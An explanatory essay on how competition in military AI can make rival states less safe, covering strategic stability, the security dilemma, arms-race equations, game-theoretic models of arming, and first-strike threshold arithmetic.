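# How competition in military AI can make rival states less safe

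## What it means for one state's military AI to raise another's risks

Military AI means the machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use, from software that sorts intelligence to weapons that select their own targets. Much of the debate about it concerns malfunctions or the ethics of letting a machine kill. Scholars of international security also ask whether these systems can make a rival state less safe even when they work as intended, and whether the rival's response then makes the state that owns them less safe.

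Suppose state A adds machine learning to its surveillance satellites. Its leaders want earlier warning of an attack and have no plan to attack anyone. A neighbouring state, B, keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks that move around so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. These missiles are part of B's second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and hit back. A's new software combines satellite images with radar and drone data, and it finds the trucks far sooner than human analysts could. B's missiles are unchanged, but its leaders are now less sure that enough of them would survive an attack.

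Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes both this mechanism and its limits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Algorithms could plausibly track mobile launchers in close to real time. To destroy them, though, A would have to follow all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its missiles or aircraft, and wait for those to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved. Horowitz expects an attacker to hesitate. This may reassure B only a little, because B's leaders cannot inspect A's software and have to plan for whatever version A fields next.

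So B may scatter its trucks early in a crisis, or let local officers fire without an order from the capital. Both steps make the missiles harder to eliminate. They also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, as the nuclear policy scholar James Acton points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), and such a missile would probably land in A.

### The functions of military AI

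Horowitz defines artificial intelligence as machines doing tasks that people used to believe required human intelligence. He notes that what counts as AI under this definition changes over time. Once a computer could win at chess, for example, people called that programming. Sorting military AI by function gives more stable categories. It also suits the technology, because AI is not itself a weapon and mostly improves other technologies, as Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, points out in the roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*.

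Intelligence analysis is among the oldest military uses of AI. By 2017 the US military was applying machine learning to large amounts of data through a programme called Project Maven, and the Chinese military was pursuing similar research, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2017). Decision support software combines reports into a picture of the battle or suggests courses of action to a commander. Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person approving each one. In cyber operations, software looks for flaws in an enemy's networks or defends one's own. In nuclear warning, software detects missile launches by pattern recognition. Horowitz notes that designers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones.

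Military uses of AI overlap: a program that recognises missile trucks for early warning can also identify them as bombing targets. Much of the difficulty that follows comes from this overlap.

### Strategic stability

A new system that makes war between nuclear powers more likely weakens strategic stability, a concept from the Cold War that has two parts. Crisis stability means that no rival would gain by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that no rival would gain by rapidly building up its arms.

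The reasoning behind the first part comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960, as Acton retells it, that fear of a first strike can cause one. If the side that strikes first can destroy the other's weapons, leaders who believe an attack is coming may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking. An attack made on that belief is pre-emptive. A preventive attack is made by a state that expects its rival to be much stronger later and would rather fight now.

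Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as the same thing over different timescales. A state worried about losing its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level over hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build more over years. He gives the Soviet missiles in Cuba as an example of a slower response. In early 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had studied a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The plan was never carried out, but learning of it seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba, much closer to American cities.

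Acton also insists on counting conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces or the means to operate them. The software used to aim those weapons must count too.

Not everyone uses the term this way. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a Russian publication comparing national interpretations, takes the two-part definition as its baseline and calls it one of the narrowest available. According to Acton, Russian officials often stretch the term to cover the whole military balance. Some Chinese scholars doubt that it fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. A deeper objection is that wars are caused by political disputes rather than force postures. Acton concedes most of this. Schelling claimed only that weapons can help cause a breakdown in relations that are already close to one.

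### The security dilemma and the balance between offence and defence

A's leaders in the satellite example wanted only to be safer. The scholar John Herz called this predicament the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no higher authority to protect them gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. This can happen even when neither side wants a war.

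*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard analysis. A footnote quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built a line, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, each would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but he did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

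Jervis explained such situations with two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. For a state, staying means disarming or holding back, and leaving means arming. Each player ranks the outcomes as follows:

1. everyone cooperates;
2. he defects while the others cooperate;
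3. everyone defects;
4. he cooperates while another defects.

In the Stag Hunt, each player most prefers that they hunt the stag together, so only mistrust can prevent cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and mutual cooperation ranks second. Greed and fear both favor defection, which is the only rational choice in a single round. Cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to meet again indefinitely.

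Cooperating while the other side defects is a state's worst outcome in both games, and Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign. If B's leaders believe A's satellites work, they will expect to lose more by wrongly trusting A.

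According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when the offence-defence balance favours defence, and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones, so that a state can protect itself without alarming others. Military AI makes the second condition hard to meet. Horowitz observes that outsiders cannot directly see how much autonomy a weapon has, and an update may change its behaviour without changing its appearance. Whether military AI favours defence or attack is unknown. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that strategists know neither how rivals will use AI in battle nor how powerful it will become, and that either uncertainty is enough to heighten existing fears between the United States and China. He suggested that militaries demonstrate new tactics in public, as the Chinese navy did with a fleet of more than fifty drones. This would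 reduce uncertainty, though a convincing demonstration might also give a rival a more definite reason for fear.

Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete, whatever the balance between offence and defence. If he is right, military AI gives states a new thing to compete over, but it did not create the competition, and more defensive AI would not end it.

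### Superiority and security

In the security dilemma, B reacts because its leaders feel threatened. But a state can also endanger others without their noticing. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A risk externality is a danger that one state's decision imposes on others and that the state does not fully consider when deciding. For example, if A saves a year by fielding an unreliable autonomous patrol boat, A gets the boat sooner, but B's sailors are among the people it may shoot at by mistake.

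American forces seek technological superiority over every possible opponent, usually on the grounds that it deters attacks. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig accepted that this is a strong reason but objected that deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". The threat of retaliation does not prevent coding errors, for example. Danzig argued that technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive will produce accidents and emergent effects, meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from the interaction of many parts. They will also offer openings for sabotage.

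New military technology spreads soon after its invention, often to states that spend less on safety and care less about it. The leading state therefore faces its own accidents and, a little later, other states' accidents, along with a growing number of encounters between its machines and theirs. Danzig concluded that we should expect progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. Anything other states release by accident could become as much a problem for the United States as for them.

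A common safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision. Danzig thought this was of little and declining use. *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018), which reports an interview with him, argues that modern commanders see the battle through screens, and that a person whose information all comes from the machine is hardly an independent check on it. In the article's hypothetical example, software blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the US power grid, so the president still decides whether to retaliate but is considering the wrong country. Testing helps less than it does for civilian products, because a driverless car can practise on real roads, while no test range can reproduce what an enemy will think of.

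Danzig admitted the argument's weak point, which is that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. He reasoned by analogy from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, and the analogies do not show that extra accidents would outweigh the attacks that superiority prevents. He still wanted the United States to move forward, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the Pentagon needed "to get out of bed" on AI. His advice in 2018 was to design for failure from the start and to help opponents control their own systems. Helping opponents is unusual advice for a military, but it follows directly from the externality.

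### Four channels of danger, and three objections

The arguments so far point to four channels through which one state's military AI can endanger another.

In the satellite example, one state's AI raises a rival's risks by making the rival's forces more vulnerable. The same could happen at sea, where networks of sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect missile submarines as they pass. Horowitz is sceptical here too, since this would require a very large number of sensors, better batteries and better algorithms. Fear of such a capability can matter before it exists. In 2013, Acton already counted China's worry about whether its forces would survive among the possible reasons for its nuclear build-up.

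One state's military AI can raise another's risks by shortening its time to decide, even without threatening its nuclear forces. Militaries want AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. A government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming weapons land, or may delegate in advance the authority to fire. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry rely on snap judgement.

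Danzig discusses accidents between interacting systems. These accidents are worse between rivals because the side at fault has to convince the other that it didn't act on purpose. A captain can apologise for a collision and show the damaged rudder, but Horowitz notes that it is hard to signal that something was an accident when the cause lies in software.

The last channel is pressure to cut testing. Horowitz argues that the danger is greatest when states are enthusiastic enough to field a system but its faults are still unsolved. He also argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take chances with AI in nuclear roles, while insecure ones, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. So if A's AI weakens B's confidence in its missiles, as in the satellite example, B has more reason to trust its own unproven software. *Machine Failing*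 (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, traces them to peacetime choices by procurement officials and contractors that set the eventual users up to fail. Competition already figures in American arguments over restrictions on use, a separate issue from testing. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes a feud in which the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic's models without guardrails, in order to stay ahead of competitors.

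There are three objections to this argument. First, some analysts, including Scharre, deny that there is an AI arms race. Second, others hold that a clear lead deters rivals and so prevents more wars than it risks causing. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that Schelling himself advised President Kennedy on using nuclear weapons for coercion during the Berlin crisis. Third, better information may calm a crisis, since software that recognises a launch or a false alarm sooner would give leaders more time to think.

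### Why there is no direct test

No great powers have fought a war against each other with these systems. Horowitz finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how nuclear applications affect stability, because they are at such an early stage. With so little direct evidence, researchers use mathematical models, wargames and surveys with human players, and simulations in which language models play the part of states. They also study earlier arms races, accidents with older automation, budgets, strategic writings, and the record of diplomacy.

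None of the substitutes for direct evidence closely matches real competition in military AI. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, which leaders may not share. Past arms races involved real leaders, but they competed in battleships and missiles, which, unlike AI capabilities, an opponent could photograph. Smaller conflicts are a closer match. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine raised fears about the security of nuclear command systems, though none of these attacks directly targeted a nuclear-armed rival.

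## Models of arming: when mutual reactions settle and when they escalate

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. In his equations, an increase in one state's arms leads to an increase in the other's, without either state making a decision. Later models include decisions, and they differ on whether a state that sees its rival arm will arm faster or back down.

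### Richardson's equations

Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of its rival, B. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's arms grow. The term ky makes A arm faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax slows A's growth, because maintaining the weapons A already owns leaves less money for new ones. The term g covers every reason A would have to arm even if B had no weapons, such as an old grievance or a defence industry seeking orders. B's equation has the same form, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

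Suppose A adds one unit of arms unprompted. B adds l/b units in response before its own costs stop it, and A then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/(ab) units in total. If this total is less than one, meaning that ab exceeds kl, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the build-up settles, with A's arms at (kh + bg)/(ab − kl) and B's at (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If it is more than one, each round is larger than the last and the build-up keeps growing.

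To see how much depends on the strength of the reaction, set a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, start both sides from zero, and change only k and l. Each side then has the following arms:

| k and l | After 2 periods | After 20 periods | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 639 | never settles |

When k and l are zero, neither side reacts to the other. Both still build up for their own reasons, which analysts call parallel modernisation. When k and l are positive, each side's build-up helps to cause the other's, which is called an action-reaction dynamic. Raising the strength of the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final level by five. Yet after two periods, the race that will settle at 100 stands at 18, and the race that will never settle stands at 22. Competition in military AI is young, and an observer could not tell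 from a few years of budgets which of the two was under way.

Because the test uses the product of k and l, a strong reaction by one state is not enough to cause a runaway race. If A reacts very strongly (k = 2) but B barely reacts (l = 0.4), the build-up settles with A at 150 and B at 70. If l rises to 0.6, the build-up never settles.

The equations apply to a measurable quantity, and military AI has no obvious one. Spies could count battleships. Spending, drones and computer chips can also be counted, up to a point, but none of them measures how well a program finds missile trucks. B can react only to its estimate of A's software, so it won't respond to progress it doesn't know about, and it may respond to a false claim. The drag may also be weaker, because copying software costs very little, although the drones and data centres it runs on are expensive. If a and b fell from 1 to 0.8, the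 race with reactions of 0.9 would escalate, because kl (0.81) would exceed ab (0.64).

Every arms buildup eventually ends because money runs out, a war starts, or a government changes its mind. Statistical tests on past arms races can estimate how strongly states reacted to their rivals, but Richardson's equations do not account for a government that thinks ahead and decides to stop.

### Restraint as a bet on the rival

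Game theory has room for such a government. In the Stag Hunt, where each side most prefers that both hold back, B's decision depends on how far it trusts A. Give B's outcomes these values:

| | A restrains | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B restrains | 4 | 0 |
| B arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability B's leaders assign to A restraining itself. On average, restraint is then worth 4p to B, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is larger than 2 + p, so B's leaders need to be more than two-thirds confident that A will restrain itself. If they are 60% confident, they will arm, even though they would prefer that neither side did.

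If A's satellite software makes B's missile trucks easy to find, restraining alone is worth −4 to B instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and B's leaders need to be more than six-sevenths (about 86%) confident that A will restrain before they do the same. B needs much more trust than before, even though A's intentions haven't changed.

Changing one number in the table from 3 to 5 turns this Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which B would most like to arm alone. In a single round, arming is now worth 2 + 3p and holding back is worth 4p, so arming is better however confident B is that the other side will hold back. People who disagree about which game describes military AI are therefore disagreeing about whether leaders would prefer a monopoly on it to mutual restraint. Leaders rarely say which they would prefer, and the values that researchers assign to outcomes,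 whether the players are humans or language models, are only guesses at those preferences.

Jervis used the games to work out what would make cooperation more likely. For example, anything that makes mutual arming worse should help. If mutual arming is worth 1 instead of 2 in the Stag Hunt, B needs only 50% confidence to restrain itself. Danzig's warnings about accidents could have this effect if leaders on both sides believed them and also believed that the accidents come mainly from both sides being armed. A danger that fell equally on a state arming alone would make that option less attractive too.

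Leaders who look at the same balance of forces can still disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates predicted that catastrophe would become "all but certain" if the Soviets built the bomb first. Geography also matters. Jervis observed that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

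A state that becomes secure by overpowering everyone else doesn't solve the problem, because it can exploit the others, who then arm. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state would lose little if its rival cheated but a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down. Software that helps B hide its missile trucks, unlike software that helps A find them, comes close to this because it protects B without threatening A's forces.

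### Offence, defence and software

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and when defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. He combined these two conditions into four possible worlds, ranging from "doubly dangerous", where neither holds, to "doubly safe", where both do.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
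|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: a state that wants only safety buys the same arms as an aggressor, and gains by attacking early | The dilemma remains, but a state can often protect itself without threatening others much |
| Weapons look different | A state can show that its aims are peaceful, though an aggressor would still have an advantage | Doubly safe: states can buy defences and ignore each other's |

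Warships before the First World War show how hard it is to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British fleet that protected shipping lanes could also seize German colonies and trade.

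Software is harder than warships to classify as offensive or defensive, because its uses overlap and an update can change them without a rival seeing. A could try to reassure B by opening its code for inspection, but B's engineers would learn how to fool the program, and A could rewrite it the next day. Some proponents of the theory suggest a looser test, which compares how attackers and defenders fare when both sides have a weapon with how they fare when neither does. By this test, some whole weapons may still count as defensive. A short-range interceptor fixed to the ground outside a city is hard to use for an invasion, however advanced its software, but a general improvement in image recognition isn't limited by range or location.

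Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, so leaders will act on their guesses. Before 1914, strategists in Britain and Germany believed that attackers had the advantage, and trench warfare proved them wrong. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) challenges the usual view that offensive advantage makes the world more violent, using a formal model to argue that a greater advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. So evidence that AI helps attackers would not, by itself, show that it makes war more likely.

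### How small doubts spread

If both governments know they are in a Stag Hunt, it is not obvious why they would ever arm, since each knows that the other prefers mutual restraint and they can talk to each other. Jervis's explanation was partly that leaders do not understand the spiral they are in. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that rational leaders can also end up in a spiral if neither side is quite sure what the other wants. They credit Schelling with the original idea.

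In this model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy a new weapon. Each has its own cost of buying, which the other can't see. This cost is political and moral as well as financial. A government that doesn't buy when its rival does suffers a loss, d, larger than any possible cost of buying. A government that buys alone makes a small gain. A government whose cost is below that gain will buy regardless of what its rival does.

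Suppose that d is 10, the gain is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of possible governments have a cost below 0.4. But every other government faces a 5% chance that its rival is one of these, which makes buying worthwhile at any cost below 0.88 (5% of 10, plus 95% of 0.4). That covers 11% of possible governments. Since the rival can work this out too, the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 11%, and buying becomes worthwhile at any cost below about 1.46. If both sides keep reasoning this way, the share that buys rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and on the ninth pass it reaches 100%, even though 95% of possible governments would most prefer that nobody had the weapon.

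This doesn't always happen. Suppose the same 5% would buy regardless, but all the others have costs between 6 and 8. The risk of meeting a determined buyer still justifies arming only at a cost of 0.88 or less. No other government has a cost that low, so the doubt spreads no further and restraint is possible. The doubt spreads when there are enough governments that are each slightly less willing to arm than the last. Baliga and Sjöström state this as a "multiplier condition": for every possible cost c, the share of governments with costs of c or less, multiplied by d, must be at least c. When the condition holds, an arms race is certain, however few governments are determined to arm.

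Military AI could make this condition easier to meet in two ways. It would raise d if it left the unarmed side more exposed, and cheap software may increase the number of governments with low costs. However, the spread depends on mutual distrust. Baliga and Sjöström found that the doubts could not build on each other if one side's preferences were common knowledge.

They also found that talk can help even when both sides are free to lie. Before deciding whether to arm, each government sends either a friendly or a hostile message. In the solution they describe, the most peaceful governments send the friendly one, and so do the toughest, who hope to catch an unarmed rival. Governments in between, which care most about matching what the rival does, send the hostile message. If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, because each has revealed that it isn't among the toughest. If the messages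 differ, both sides arm. If both are friendly, peaceful governments don't arm, accepting the risk that the other side is lying. When determined buyers are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

A peaceful government occasionally trusts the wrong rival, as Britain did in 1935 when it signed a naval agreement with Hitler that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Baliga and Sjöström add that talking does not help when the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than from doubt about what the rival wants. Two governments could have good reason to fear each other's algorithms even after convincing each other that they want peace.

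### When toughness makes a rival back down

In Chicken, the game named after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves, a state becomes less willing to arm when it expects its rival to arm. This is the opposite of the Stag Hunt. Suppose a state gets 3 if neither side challenges the other, 4 if it challenges and the rival gives way, 2 if it gives way itself, and 0 if they collide. The state does better by challenging only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back. The Stag Hunt example had the same threshold, but there confidence in the rival's restraint led to peace rather than a challenge.

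*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) works out when each pattern applies. Two states in its model share a disputed territory, and either can send forces to take more. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other chooses whether to concede or fight, and the first mover may have an advantage in that fight. Toughness by one state provokes toughness from the other when war would do little damage and moving first gives a large advantage, provided that states care more about keeping land than about gaining it. Otherwise, toughness makes the rival back down. On this account, the Cold War was a series of games of Chicken because a war would have been so destructive.

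The model is about seizing territory, but Baliga and Sjöström extend it to investments that a state makes beforehand, such as missile defences and cybersecurity software. They assume that these investments reduce the harm war would do to the state that makes them. If A buys such a system, it has less to fear from war and looks more threatening to B. A also becomes less willing to make concessions, so B gains less by challenging it. In a game of Chicken, both effects make B more cautious, which gives A a strategic reason to buy more than it otherwise would. If each side instead responds to toughness by becoming tougher, and war would still do A great harm, A does better to hold back and let B feel safe. If war would do A little harm even without the system, A gains from buying it in either case.

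This suggests that military AI could make a state's past experience with its rival misleading. Drones that replace soldiers reduce losses in war, and software that speeds up an attack may increase the advantage of moving first. Both changes make the rivalry less like Chicken. A state that had learned to expect its rival to back down might then find it pushing back. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a powerful missile defence could cause a similar switch by greatly reducing the losses from war.

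The high cost of nuclear war seems to discourage escalation if a state can always avoid war by giving way, and Baliga and Sjöström note that their result assumes this. If states instead fear a surprise attack that starts a war automatically, high costs combined with a large first-mover advantage could make each side more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. A's satellite software gives B reason to fear such an attack.

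### The deterrence model and the case for superiority

The spiral model is a family of arguments in which rivals arm mainly because they fear each other. In the deterrence model, a rival wants something that belongs to another state, and wars start because nobody convinced the rival that trying to take it would do the rival more harm than good.

Suppose state B wants an island held by state A and values it at 10 units. A war would do B 4 units of harm, whether it won or lost. With a 50% chance of winning, B can expect to gain 1 unit by attacking, so it attacks. If A's better drones cut that chance to 30%, B can expect to lose 1 unit, so it does not attack. If A had not built the drones, B would have kept its better odds and attacked. A's restraint would not have reassured B, because B was not afraid of A.

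Deterrence theorists can point to real examples of such rivals. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, boasted that Germany's enemies had "let us slip through the risky zone" while it was still rearming. Thucydides describes the Corinthians scolding Sparta for similarly waiting until an enemy had doubled its strength. The argument is stronger for software, because an expansionist state could promise to limit its military AI and break the promise undetected.

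There is also a case for a large lead rather than equality. In Baliga and Sjöström's territory model, the risk of war rises when a weaker state begins to catch up with a much stronger rival, and falls when one side becomes so strong that the other has little reason to fight. An American official could fairly cite this as a reason to stay far ahead in military AI. In that kind of peace, however, the stronger side becomes more aggressive and the weaker side gives up territory without a war, so the weaker side may decide to race instead.

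Superiority also has to be visible to deter anyone. In *Causes of War*, a survey of economic theories of conflict, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that when each side knows its own military strength but not the other's, there may be no way of bargaining that guarantees peace. A strong state will expect a large share of whatever is in dispute, but a weak state can gain by pretending to be strong, so claims of strength are not credible unless they carry some risk of war. A state can show its strength by parading missiles, but demonstrating its best algorithm may help its rival to defeat it.

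The two models lead to opposite advice about the same rival. In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser describes the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state as strengthening one's military advantages, showing resolve and trying to weaken the rival. He argues that the solution is less simple when the other state is insecure, because policymakers have to account for the security dilemma. A's best drones might deter B if it is greedy but frighten it if it is insecure. A state can also be both, in which case A has to deter it without giving it a reason to shoot first.

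Even a state that wants only security may be right to arm. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. A build-up may raise the risk of war and still be the best choice if every alternative would have left the state worse off. This can happen when attackers have the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology makes a leading state's existing weapons obsolete. For example, if cheap autonomous drones could reliably sink aircraft carriers, the United States would have to replace much of what its lead depends on, whether or not China was racing.

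The argument doesn't justify every build-up, because whether a particular AI programme is rational depends on what else the same money could have bought. If A could make its own missiles safe by hiding them better, then buying software that hunts B's missiles would cost money and frighten B while adding little to A's safety.

### What evidence would count against each model

If two rivals' spending on military AI rose together, that would fit all of these models. To tell the models apart, researchers have to identify what each one assumes about AI and work out what they would see if that assumption were false.

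| Model | Assumption about military AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's equations | Each state can roughly measure the other's AI and reacts in proportion | One state's visible programme grows sharply for domestic reasons, and the rival's plans do not change |
| Stag Hunt | Leaders prefer mutual restraint to having the technology alone | A government that is confident of its rival's restraint fields the system anyway |
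| Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | Leaders prefer having the technology alone to mutual restraint | Both sides hold back a useful system without expecting any later reward or punishment |
| Offence-defence argument | Competition eases when AI favours defence and rivals can see that it does | States compete just as hard over systems that both sides recognise as defensive |
| Spreading doubts | Leaders are unsure how willing the rival is to arm, and know that the rival is unsure about them | The build-up continues unchanged after one side's aims have become clear to both |
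| Chicken | A clash would be worse than giving way | Rivals who both expect a ruinous war answer each challenge with another |
| Deterrence | The rival wants gains and can recognise superiority | The rival responds to a visible lead by taking more risks, and to restraint by showing restraint |
| Rational arming | No less threatening option would give the state as much safety | The state passed over a cheaper and less alarming defence that its own analysts expected to work as well |

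The most useful evidence about B's motives would come from a change in A's arming that B did not cause. If a budget crisis forced A to suspend an AI programme, B should slow its own if it is arming out of fear, and speed up or become bolder if it is expansionist. This test works only if B notices the suspension, and although satellites can photograph an empty shipyard, they can't easily show that programmers have stopped working on a targeting system.

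## Models of attack: when waiting looks more dangerous than striking

A government that misjudges its rival and builds too many weapons can cut the next budget, but it can't undo an attack made for the same reason. In a crisis, leaders who would much prefer peace may have only minutes to decide whether waiting has become more dangerous than striking first.

### The threshold for a first strike

Let S be a state's loss if it is struck first. Let F be its loss if it strikes first, which depends mostly on how many enemy weapons survive to hit back. If neither side attacks, the state loses nothing. If leaders put the chance of an enemy attack at p, the expected loss is pS from waiting and F from striking, so they do better to strike when p is higher than F/S.

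In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". If S is 100 and F is 60, a state strikes only when it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If F falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20%, and leaders may strike on an ambiguous radar reading that they would once have waited out. The rival's leaders can work out that the state will now act on weaker evidence, which gives them more reason to expect an attack.

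A weapon can also lower a rival's threshold by raising S. Ellsberg, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise attack could destroy most of them, so they would add little to the retaliation that a Soviet attacker faced, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. If they raised F for the Soviet Union from 60 to 62 and S from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 60% to 41%, and missiles meant to strengthen deterrence would have weakened it. The American threshold would fall too, because an American first strike would now achieve more.

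Submarines and mobile missiles reduce the other side's incentive to strike first, because they can hit back after an attack but add little to a first strike. If one side had enough of them, Ellsberg reasoned, the other would prefer to wait even if it were certain an attack was coming.

Software that lets A find B's missile trucks has a similar effect to the missiles in Europe. It lowers F for A, which can destroy more of B's force by striking first, and raises S for B, which stands to lose more of that force by waiting. Both states' thresholds for striking fall, even if A's leaders bought the software only for early warning.

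### Whether fear multiplies

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war. His answer, set out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), was mostly no.

In his example, each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking a player who waits, −0.5 for waiting and being attacked, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by mistake or because its aims are more hostile than they seem. Both players know these chances. If each chance is 20%, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. Since each can see that the other will wait, neither has reason to fear more than the original 20% risk of attack.

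If one player's chance of attacking by mistake rises to 80%, the other gets −0.14 by waiting and 0.1 by attacking, so it attacks. The first player expects this and attacks too. The threshold in this example is 50%. Below it, the players' fears do not reinforce each other at all, and just above it both attack, even if one of them had no chance of attacking by mistake.

A rivalry can therefore look calm until something moves the limit on the chance of error, which is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack. If better targeting raised that value from 0.5 to 0.85, and the loss from being surprised rose to match, the limit would drop from 50% to 15%. Two players whose 20% chance of error had been harmless would now attack each other. A long crisis can have the same effect. When players move in turn, a 5% chance of a mistaken attack at each turn adds up to a 51% chance over fourteen turns.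 The player who moves first foresees this and attacks at once.

Schelling did find one way for each side's fear to increase the other's. A householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs may shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. The burglar sees this nervousness and becomes nervous too, which makes the householder more likely to shoot. The equations for this have much the same form as Richardson's. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of attacking even when it sees no danger, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the other side's chance of attacking. Both chances settle at 20%. If they rise by 0.8 of a point instead, both settle at 50%.

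Schelling's more comforting result depends on each player knowing how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Military AI weakens this assumption because governments don't know how likely their own new software is to cause a mistaken attack, let alone a rival's.

Schelling also showed that a state can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to work. If surprise succeeded only 40% of the time, the limit in his example would rise from 50% to 80%. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business. By this logic, A might pay to improve B's warning system. Danzig's advice to help opponents control their own machines is similar.

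### The arithmetic of destroying an arsenal

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, before it can use them. Suppose B has 100 mobile launchers and A attacks them all at once. If A has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, and success against one has no effect on success against another, the results are as follows:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
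|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

The seemingly small technical improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 turns a hopeless attack into one that succeeds completely more than a third of the time. Suppose A loses 15 from a first strike whatever happens, through fallout and lost allies for example, and another 4.5 for each surviving launcher. The improvement then lowers F from 60 to about 20, as in the earlier example.

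This may exaggerate the temptation, because leaders would probably care more about losing the first city than the tenth. If A loses 60 from any retaliation, however small, F falls only to 38, because there is still a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives.

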